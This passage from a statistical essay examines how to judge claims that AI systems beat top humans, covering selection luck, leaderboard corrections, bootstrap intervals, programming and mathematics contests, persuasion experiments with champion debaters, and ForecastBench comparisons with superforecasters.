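where reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a test of 50 items, the reliability is about 0.38, and someone who scores 84% has an estimated true accuracy of 75%. On a test of 500 items, the reliability is 0.86 and the estimate is 82%. A paper that reports 84% as the level of a top performer could therefore be 9 points too high or 2 points too high, depending on the length of the test.

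### Select first, then retest

The remedy is to select the top people on one set of items and compare them with the model on a fresh set, where their luck on the first set no longer helps them. In the example with 100 equal people, the winner on the first set averages 80% on the second, the correct 10 points behind the model.

Retesting also removes most of the people who outscore the model only by chance. If 6% of people do so on the first set, about 6% of those do so again on the second, or about one in 300 of the original group.

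The winner of a short first round is often not the best person in the group. The retest gives an unbiased score for whoever was chosen, but that person may be only the fifth best, so the score tends to understate what the very best can do. A longer first round helps, as does retesting ten people instead of one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a four-round elimination tournament to select people before its main experiment.

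Researchers need a fresh set even when they select a group. If they take the top tenth of people and average the same scores they were selected on, the average includes their good luck. This makes the group look better than it is, so a model that still beats it has passed a harder test than the researchers intended.

### The best of many models

The same luck raises a model's reported score when researchers report only the best of ten models, ten prompts or ten runs of one model.

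Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured the effect on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring the leader again on the other. The leader's first score was off by 2.38 points on average. A full benchmark has twice as many tasks, which should reduce the error to about 1.7 points.

They also developed a correction for public leaderboards. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, ranks the models on that sample and measures how far the winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, two systems shared first place with 79.2%. The correction reduced their score to 78.3%, and 13 of the 173 systems were too close to separate from the leaders.

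A correction of 0.9 points matters because the leads that developers announce are often smaller than that. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Shorter tests can need larger corrections. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50 tasks, the correction was 3.86 points and the leading group contained 19 of 81 models. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks.

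A leaderboard can't show how many versions of a model a developer tested privately. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a case in which Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison platform before releasing the best one. If 27 variants all had a true accuracy of 80% and took a 500-item test, the best score would be about 3.6 points too high, assuming the scores varied independently. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this excess. If their scores had a correlation of 0.9, it would be only 1.1 points.

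Yang and Chen calculate how many unreported variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped counting as evidence, given how similar the variants are. They don't try to guess how many the developer actually tested. Most leads are too small to count as evidence even if nobody selected the best of several variants. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, this was true for 391 of the 394 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks that they checked.

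The claim that the best model beat the best human therefore compares two top scores that were both probably inflated by luck. The inflation is larger on whichever side had more entrants of similar ability. If researchers retest only the people, they remove the luck from the human score but not from the model's.

### One student and more than 40 models

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows how these problems combine. People and language models judged whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, one specific person, or any member of a category, as in "any expert worth their salt". More than 40 combinations of model and prompt labelled 174 comments, but the 73 people labelled only 48 each because the whole set would have taken several hours.

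One student came first with 95.7%. Kimi K3, an open model that could also search the web, came second with 94.5%, and seven more model configurations followed before the next person, who scored 89.6%. But the student and the models had not answered the same questions, so Hartmann scored the models again on only the comments the student had annotated. The best model on those comments, Claude Opus 4.1, got 89.9%. Hartmann therefore rejected the hypothesis that the most accurate annotator would be a model.

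Matching the items was the right approach, but there are very few of them. The student's score of 95.7% isn't possible on 48 comments, but all the percentages in the matched comparison fit 46, of which the student got 44 right. The 95% range for the student's true accuracy is then 85% to more than 99%, and the lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is less than three comments. Even if Claude missed both of the comments the student missed and three others, the student would lead only 3–0 on the comments where they differed. Two equally good annotators who differ on three comments would split 3–0 in one direction or the other a quarter of the time.

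Kimi K3 isn't among the three models listed for the student's comments. Either it fell from 94.5% to 87% or lower on them, or Hartmann didn't update this comparison after adding newer models. The second explanation seems quite likely because Kimi K3 was among the last additions. If so, nobody has compared the first-placed human with the second-placed model on the same questions.

The student is almost certainly much better than most of the others. If all 73 people had a true accuracy of 70%, about the group's average, the top scorer would get around 85%, so luck alone can't explain the student's 95.7%. But because the student finished first out of 73 on so few comments, that score is more likely to overstate the student's true accuracy than to understate it.

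Hartmann also compared the models with a selected group of 20 people, who averaged 78.5%. To be selected, people had to do better than chance on comments that needed extra context, and then be in the top half of those who remained. Hartmann used the same answers to select people and to score them, so 78.5% is probably an overestimate. The selection may also have removed strong annotators. Hartmann had recruited seven local students for their strong results in linguistics classes. They averaged 80.8%, but only two of them were selected. Each person had only four of the comments that needed context, which is too few to judge anyone on.

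The finding that Kimi K3 beats the average annotator still holds, because its 16-point lead over the selected group is much too large to be luck. But it is still unclear who is best. Hartmann could settle this by giving another 200 comments to the student, a few other high scorers and one model chosen in advance.

### Treating people and questions as samples

A claim about accountants in general depends equally on which accountants took part and which exercises they did. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 attempts, but those attempts covered only four exercises. If those four were a random sample of all such exercises, the model could still fall short of full marks on up to 53% of the others. Counting the 20 attempts as 20 different exercises would wrongly lower that figure to 14%, because repeating an exercise provides no information about different ones.

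Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several doctors (the readers) examine scans from many patients (the cases), and the analysis allows for chance in which doctors and patients were chosen. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a paper on how the Food and Drug Administration reviews these devices, explains that the conclusions can apply to other doctors and patients only if both groups are representative and the statistics account for variation in both.

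In the simplest design, every reader examines every case. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists each read the same 360 breast scans, once with AI support and once without. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* quotes advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more. That advice concerns readers' average performance, and a model that beat all four readers in a study could still be worse than half the profession.

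Suppose 20 people each answer the same 100 items, with an average accuracy of 70%. People's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, items differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the remaining variation in single answers has a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error of the group's average is then

√(10²/20 + 20²/100 + 40²/2,000) = 3.1 points

A researcher who treats the 2,000 answers as independent gets a standard error of only 1.0 point and reports an interval a third as wide as it should be. Collecting more answers from the same 20 people barely helps, because the first term doesn't shrink. Even with unlimited items, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

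Researchers can estimate this uncertainty without a formula by using the bootstrap. They draw 20 people at random from the 20 they tested, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear two or three times and others not at all. They draw 100 items in the same way, score the drawn people and the model on the drawn items, and record the model's lead. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the recorded leads as the interval.

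Owen (2007) studied this method of drawing the rows and columns of a data table separately in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*. The method slightly overstates the uncertainty. In the example above, it would give about 3.4 points instead of 3.1. Statisticians have proved that no bootstrap is exactly right for data of this kind, but an interval that is 10% too wide is far better than one that is two thirds too narrow.

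The method also works when people answer different items. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the rule that if a person is drawn twice and an item three times, that person's answer to that item counts six times. Combinations that nobody tested contribute nothing. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to data with more than two sources of variation, which could include different prompts or repeated runs of a model.

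For example, *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) reports a study in which 32 clinicians each assessed 25 patients, drawn at random from a pool of 195, with and without AI assistance. The researchers resampled clinicians and patients separately, and kept each clinician's two answers about a patient together. A study that compares people with a model should likewise keep the human and model answers to each item together, because an item that is hard for one may also be hard for the other.

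The bootstrap can't replace the 3/n rule, because it only resamples people who were in the study and can't account for stronger people who weren't. If a model beats all 12 people by a wide margin, it also beats everyone in every resample, so the bootstrap interval for the share of people better than the model is 0% to 0%.

### A test procedure

A study that follows these steps can support or refute a claim that a model is in the top tenth or the top hundredth of a group.

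1. **Fix the population and the cut-off.** Write both down before testing anyone, for example "US accountants with three to ten years of experience" and "top 10%". Plan for about 200 people for a top-10% claim, unless the model is likely to beat almost everyone.
2. **Draw the people at random.** A professional register is better than an advert. Record how many people refuse, and pay enough that the best have a reason to take part and try hard.
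3. **Fix the model.** Choose the version, prompt, tools and number of attempts on practice items that won't appear in the test.
4. **Select.** Split the test items at random into two sets. Give the first set to everyone, including the model, and pick out the people who score above the model or only slightly below it. The items must be hard enough that nobody is close to full marks.
5. **Retest.** Give those people and the model the second set, under the same conditions. It can be much longer than the first, because few people have to take it.
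6. **Compare item by item.** For each person, count the items that only the person got right and the items that only the model got right. Suppose the model is right on 90% of items and the person on 85%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of items. It then takes about 236 shared items for the 5-point gap to be twice its standard error. If they answered different items, each would need about 348.
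7. **Report an interval for the share of people above the model.** If five of 200 people are still ahead after the retest, the estimate is 2.5% and the 95% interval is 0.8% to 5.7%, which supports "top 10%" but not "top 1%". If nobody is ahead, report 3/n as the upper limit. Bootstrap over people and items to see how far the count depends on the particular questions, and say how many of the leads are too small to be sure of.

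## Contests against champions

A random sample rarely includes the best people in a field, and any it does include may not try very hard. Contests partly solve both problems. The entrants have competed against each other for years, so organisers know who the strongest are, and prizes and reputations give entrants a reason to try hard.

A world final may have only 12 human entrants, the same number as the accounting study in the previous section. Twelve accountants are far too few to represent a profession, but the finalists don't have to represent anyone else, because the claim is about how the AI compares with them. However, a final may consist of a single problem, and its time limit or rules on tools may favour either the AI or the humans.

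### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, holds its World Tour Finals in Tokyo. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that find exact answers to mathematically difficult problems. In the heuristic division, they all work on one open-ended problem, such as planning production in a factory, and the program with the best results wins.

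AtCoder invited 12 people to each division of its 2026 finals based on their 2025 results. First place in a contest earned 100 points, second place 75 and thirtieth place 1, and the points added up over the year. The final uses new problems, so it works like the retest in the previous section.

OpenAI sponsored the 2025 heuristic final and entered a model in it. The ten-hour contest took place on 16 July, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). The model led for most of that time, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won. The model finished second, ahead of the other 11 finalists.

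GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Psyho and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%. The points depend on how the organisers chose to score this one problem, so the margin doesn't mean Psyho is 9.5% better at programming. The ranking didn't depend on a lucky fit to the test data seen during the contest, because AtCoder treats the standings during a heuristic contest as provisional and determines the final ranking by running each program on new inputs.

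In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions. The heuristic final now lasted two days, with no submissions overnight, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). The organisers had picked a problem they thought would suit people. Psyho still guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

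The algorithm final had five problems and lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The runner-up, a Belarusian programmer known as tourist, scored 4,300. None of the 12 human finalists solved problems C or E.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. Tourist's total must therefore come from A, B and D. The system solved C quickly but needed about three hours for D, so different problems were hard for people and for the AI, even at this level.

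### How much of a win is luck

If 13 entrants are equally skilled, each has a 7.7% chance of winning, so a single win by the AI would be weak evidence that it was better than the others. The chance that it would win two independent contests of this kind is 0.6%, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for two wins.

But this calculation only tests whether the AI is better than a typical finalist. Suppose that in each division, the AI and the strongest person each have a 30% chance of winning, and the other 11 people share the remaining 40%. The AI would then have a 9% chance of winning both contests, so two wins can't rule out that it is no better than the strongest person in either.

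The margin in the algorithm final is more informative, because a different outcome on any one problem would not have changed the winner. The system would still have beaten tourist by 1,500 points if it had failed to solve E, and it would still have won if tourist had also solved either C or E. Tourist was the strongest finalist on the day and, according to AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026), had also come first in the 2025 qualifying season.

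The unsolved problems provide evidence from within a single contest. If only one of 13 equally skilled entrants solves a problem, the chance that it is the AI is one in 13. If success on C is independent of success on E, the chance that it is the AI both times is again 0.6%. This figure can't simply be multiplied by the chance of winning both divisions, because solving C and E helped the system win.

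Some finalists might have been able to solve C, even though none did. They had to divide seven hours among five problems, and someone who spent the afternoon on D may have had too little time left for C. Because the system got full marks, its score also doesn't show how much harder a problem it could have solved.

### An open contest with 804 people

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, regularly enters its ALE-Agent in AtCoder's open heuristic contests. On 14 December 2025, the agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people. The task was to plan production with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected it to be difficult for language models.

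A win over a larger field isn't necessarily more impressive, because adding 700 weaker programmers to a final would hardly make it harder to win. If all 805 entrants had been equally skilled, the agent's chance of winning would have been 0.12%, far lower than in a final with 13 entrants. But anyone can enter an open contest, and most of the other 804 probably had no realistic chance of coming first.

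Some very strong programmers took part, including yosupo, who was level with the agent midway through the contest and finished second. But AtCoder makes sure that the world's best dozen compete in its finals, and nobody had done that for this contest.

This was also the agent's first win after a series of attempts, and the best of many results is partly due to luck. The agent's rating, which combines its results over many contests, ranked it 66th among active users. The rating is a better guide to the agent's usual level, though it may be slow to reflect recent improvements. The short format may also have helped. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, said the agent had tended to do especially well in short contests.

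### Ties at full marks

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for people under 20, has six problems worth 7 points each. In July 2026, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100%, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 100%.

The systems outscored 659 people and tied with seven. Counting only the people they outscored puts them at the 98.9th percentile, just outside the top 1%, even though a higher score was impossible. Counting each tie as half a win puts them at the 99.5th. The olympiad's scoreboard (IMO, 2026) shows 100% beside the rank of contestants with full marks.

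However ties are treated, the scores can't show whether the systems are better at these problems than the seven students. In 2025 the scores still separated the top contestants from the best AI systems, because five contestants had full marks and the best AI systems did not. By 2026 the scores couldn't even rank the leading AI systems against each other. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

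*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants, whose best score was 498.27. Neither score reached the maximum, so the scoring limit did not reduce the AI's 37-point lead. However, this result comes from a single contest, for which the researchers had built a special version of their system.

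### Champion debaters and persuasion

There is no world championship for persuading strangers in text conversations, so researchers have to find the best persuaders themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, which means they published their plans before collecting the data.

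In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by how much more opinions changed than after a non-political chat with ChatGPT. The AI persuaders included Gemini, Grok, and several versions of Claude and ChatGPT.

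| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | a sample of online workers representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | staff of a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
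| 56 elite debaters | semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each lead has a 95% range of about 1.5 points either way, so chance can't explain any of them.

The tournament's four elimination rounds took three weeks. Entrants averaged only about eight conversations each, so luck must have helped some of them. But when the main experiment tested the winners in new conversations, they were still 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople, so the tournament had found people with real skill.

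The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They chose the policy proposals they expected to argue best, and the other groups then had to use the same ones. The researchers paid the debaters for about eight hours of preparation and offered them prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus that depended on how they did relative to the AI.

The debaters are champions at a related skill, since they normally speak in front of judges rather than type messages to strangers. The tournament did test written persuasion, but it drew its entrants from online workers. We can't assume that either group included the world's best written persuaders, and according to the paper, experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

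The researchers also looked for individuals who could match the AI. Over the first two experiments, they made 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness, including two for each debater who took part in both. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in those experiments. However, each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and the method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group's average, which would make an outstanding debater look closer to average.

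Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average by a conventional test. The researchers would have expected about 16 by chance, so the three are no evidence of a real exception. They also estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a new persuader from any of these groups would beat the AI. This estimate is less reliable because it assumes that a normal curve holds far from the mean.

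The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

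### Slowing the AI down

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by about one point to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. The AI in the same experiment was still 4.1 points ahead.

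The debaters had originally written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that sent messages of about 55 words after an average of 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

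The paper attributes most of the AI's normal advantage to the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims, and the slowed version made about 12. Across the groups and AI versions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well.

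The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. They tied with an AI that made more than twice as many. The AI had lost 4.2 points when its claims were cut by two thirds, so a difference this large should have left the debaters three or four points behind. They seem to have had another advantage that the AI's speed and volume had hidden, perhaps a better choice of claims.

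### How time, computing and attempts affect the winner

The time limit can decide a contest. OpenAI's model led for most of the 2025 heuristic final, so a four-hour version might well have had a different winner. We can't be sure, because people work differently when they know they have only four hours. A longer contest isn't always better for people, because fatigue affects them and not the program. Psyho said he felt "barely alive" after ten hours.

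METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. AI agents did better than human experts when both had little time, but the experts did better when both had much longer.

The 2026 heuristic final suggests that people now need far more time to catch up with AI, at least in this kind of programming. In 2025, Psyho overtook the AI within ten hours. A year later, nobody did so in two days, and Psyho guessed that it would take several more days. Each final had only one problem, so the size of the change is uncertain.

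Contests rarely equalise the computing power available to entrants. Sakana's agent called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 4,773 times in four hours. This cost about $1,300, or $325 an hour, far more than most programmers earn. OpenAI's system at the 2026 finals also used extra computing, through a small program built around a model comparable to GPT-5.6. The system had no internet access.

Extra computing can raise a model's score to gold-medal level, so we can't say whether a model would win gold without specifying how much computing it can use. On the problems from the 2025 informatics olympiad, one of Ginsburg's smaller models scored 291 points, well below the gold threshold of 438.3. When the researchers had the same model repeatedly write, test and improve different solutions, it scored 468.

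AI systems often use extra computing to generate several solutions, then submit the one they rate highest. After the 2025 mathematics olympiad, the mathematician Emily Riehl objected to this in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. She compared it to letting several students work independently and then hand in the best of their solutions, which would probably raise human scores too.

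The objection to multiple attempts is strongest when they run in parallel, because the system then gets several contestants' worth of working time. But a student also tries ideas on scrap paper and discards most of them, and choosing the right one is part of the skill. A system has to make the same kind of choice among its attempts, which is easier in programming, where it can run its code on examples, than in a mathematics contest that requires written proofs.

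Rules about submissions count only the answers that a contestant sends in, so they don't limit private attempts. In AtCoder's algorithm final, each wrong submission adds five minutes to a contestant's time, which breaks ties on points. A system that privately rejects a hundred wrong programs and submits the right one receives no penalty. At the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, an OpenAI model needed nine submissions to solve the hardest problem, which no human team solved. Willison (2025) adds that OpenAI's models could run and test code there but couldn't use the internet.

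AI systems and human contestants may even be graded differently. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, representatives of AI companies walked around the closing party of the 2025 mathematics olympiad with laptops, asking coordinators to mark their systems' solutions on the spot. Official marking uses confidential marking schemes and discussion among coordinators. The olympiad's president said the organisation couldn't verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. In 2026 the AI entrants had a time limit. Xiaohongshu says the rules also banned human help and the organisers graded the solutions, but none of these conditions limits how much computing an entrant can use.

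### Equal conditions or natural ones

Researchers who want to compare skill have good reason to make conditions equal. The unrestricted AI could send roughly five times as many words as the champions, so a win would not prove that its arguments were better. When researchers slowed it down so that both sides had similar time and space for each message, it was about as persuasive as the champions.

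But no contest can make everything equal. The slowed AI's conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it still sent more text overall. Fixing the number of turns would have removed that difference, but also any advantage from being better at keeping people interested. If the contest equalized computing costs instead, the result could change whenever an AI company changed its prices.

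Natural conditions are better for predicting what AI will do in the world. A political campaign has no reason to make its chatbot wait 92 seconds before replying, and a company with a difficult scheduling problem would not limit its software to the number of ideas one programmer could try in a day. Speed, volume and easy repetition are among the main reasons to use AI, so removing them would make its likely effects look too small.

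Conditions must then be natural for people too, and they weren't entirely natural in the persuasion experiments. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, canvassers could paste in prepared answers, speak to people face to face, or use AI. The people they talked to could also walk away, whereas the participants were paid to take part.

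It also matters whether the effects last. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversations. They hadn't preregistered this follow-up. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable. In the donation experiment, neither side's effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

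This study measured how much the conditions matter by testing the AI both ways. Speed and length were worth 4.2 points to the AI, about as much as its whole lead over the coached debaters. Programming contests could measure the effect of computing power by running each AI system with several budgets and publishing all the scores. People could then see whether the system beats the champions with $100 of computing or only with $100,000.

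## Forecasting: models against the best human forecasters

Most of the contests in the previous section took place once, or once a year. Forecasting allows more regular comparisons, because new questions come up every week and forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known. A model can't have seen the answers in training, since nobody knows them when it makes its forecast. Two organisations have repeatedly compared AI systems with top human forecasters, and in 2026 both found gaps too small to distinguish from luck. Forecasters disagree about how to interpret those results.

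### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% yields 0.25.

Metaculus compares two forecasters, or two teams, with a head-to-head score:

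100 × ln(bots' probability / humans' probability)

The bots' score is 100 × ln(bot probability / human probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of 0 means the two sides did equally well. Suppose the bots give an event 80% and the humans give it 90%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9) = −11.8. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.2/0.1) = +69.3. The humans, who were more confident, gain a little if they are right and lose much more if they are wrong.

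### Why a median beats its members

Both organisations take the median of several people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which happen.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0.117 |
| Forecaster B | 70% | 50% | 90% | 0.117 |
| Forecaster C | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.117 |
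| Median | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.090 |

The median beats all three people because each is badly off on a different event, and the median discards the outlying forecast each time. Taking the median wouldn't help if all three had made the same mistake.

Comparisons with "superforecasters" usually use the group's combined forecast, which is better than a typical superforecaster's. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that this was unfair to AI, since the institute was comparing one model with a crowd. The objection is weaker for the best current systems, which themselves combine several models' forecasts.

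### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that sets 500 new questions each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One example is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

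The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters, who made them in July 2024. The latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains the adjustment for market questions on the main leaderboard. A question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Subtracting this from a forecaster's Brier score shows how much better or worse the forecaster did than the market.

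On the 57 market questions that have been settled, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, had an adjusted score of −0.0220 on its own, later questions. Both beat the market, Cassi AI by slightly more.

Dataset questions have no market price, so their difficulty has to be estimated from how other forecasters did on them. Models that took part in several rounds link those rounds, as in item response theory.

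The published scores are harder to interpret than the adjusted ones. The institute adds the average difficulty of the whole question pool to each adjusted score, then converts the result to a scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi had 76.6. The superforecasters' published score fell because the pool had become harder for the market, not because their forecasts, which dated from 2024, had got worse. Published scores from April and August therefore can't be compared.

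The adjustment also assumes that beating the market is equally easy on all kinds of question. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market where the market is least certain. But allowing for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

### The parity report

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It writes its own sub-questions and search queries, gathers recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On a preliminary leaderboard covering only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

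The institute used the overall score to test whether each AI system was less accurate than the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this unfavourable to Cassi 41% of the time. The p-values for the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these p-values is below the conventional 0.05 threshold, so the institute couldn't reject equal accuracy for any of these systems.

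It listed several caveats. The human forecasts were from 2024, and the statistical link to current questions becomes less reliable over time. The results could also change as more questions are settled. The intervals overlapped widely, which was more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### No detectable difference is not equality

A study with little data will rarely find a difference, even a large one, so a p-value of 0.41 doesn't show that the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is small. Nor does it mean there is a 41% chance that the two are equal. If the institute had tested Cassi on only five questions, it would almost certainly have found Cassi "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters, and quite possibly from a bad forecaster too.

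Dominus's figures are too imprecise to show whether Cassi or the superforecasters are better on market questions. The 95% interval for the lead over the market is 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters and 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi. Cassi is ahead by 0.0047. If the two estimates are independent, as they roughly should be because they share no questions, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters'.

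That interval includes gaps that people would care about. At the start of 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 in overall Brier score. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, described that lead as about a year of AI progress. If superforecasters' true lead over Cassi on market questions were 0.017, a comparison of this size would fail to detect it about 60% of the time.

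To show that two forecasters are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would ignore. They then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the researchers run two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. The 2019 mammography study described earlier used a one-sided version of this test.

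With too few questions, an ordinary test fails to find a difference between the AI and the human forecasters, which can be mistaken for evidence of parity. An equivalence test on the same questions fails to show equivalence, so anyone claiming parity has to collect enough data to support it.

If two forecasters were equally good, an equivalence test on market questions with a margin of 0.017 would need about 4.5 times the current data to have an 80% chance of success. For the superforecasters, that means about 260 settled questions instead of 57. A margin of 0.005 would require about 3,000 questions. Having people and AI systems answer the same questions would reduce these numbers.

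### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied a week later with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the institute compares human forecasts that have not been updated since July 2024 with AI systems that keep improving.

The difficulty adjustment can't correct for this because it measures each side against the market of its own time, and the market may have changed too. If prices are more accurate in 2026 than in 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, beating them by 0.02 is harder than it was. If they are less accurate, Cassi's score overstates its skill. The human forecasters have probably changed as well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. A new human round would therefore partly measure people working with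 AI.

Good Judgment also points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. The institute's median captures part of a group's advantage, but not what people learn from each other's arguments. The lack of updating is less of a problem for fairness, since AI systems also forecast each market question only once. But a client who pays for months of revised forecasts would learn little from a comparison of single forecasts.

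Good Judgment also disputes the choice of questions. It says that some market questions, such as the one about Messi and Ronaldo, are really dataset questions because anyone can settle them with a sports database. This objection is weaker, because a database can settle the question only after the World Cup, while forecasters have to judge in advance how two ageing footballers will play. Good Judgment has a stronger case when it says that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with very little data, which a benchmark built from popular markets may rarely cover.

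The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be out yet. Good Judgment expects that another one-off round would only "reset the clock", and wants a continuing competition with regular updates and questions from real decision-makers.

### Copying the market

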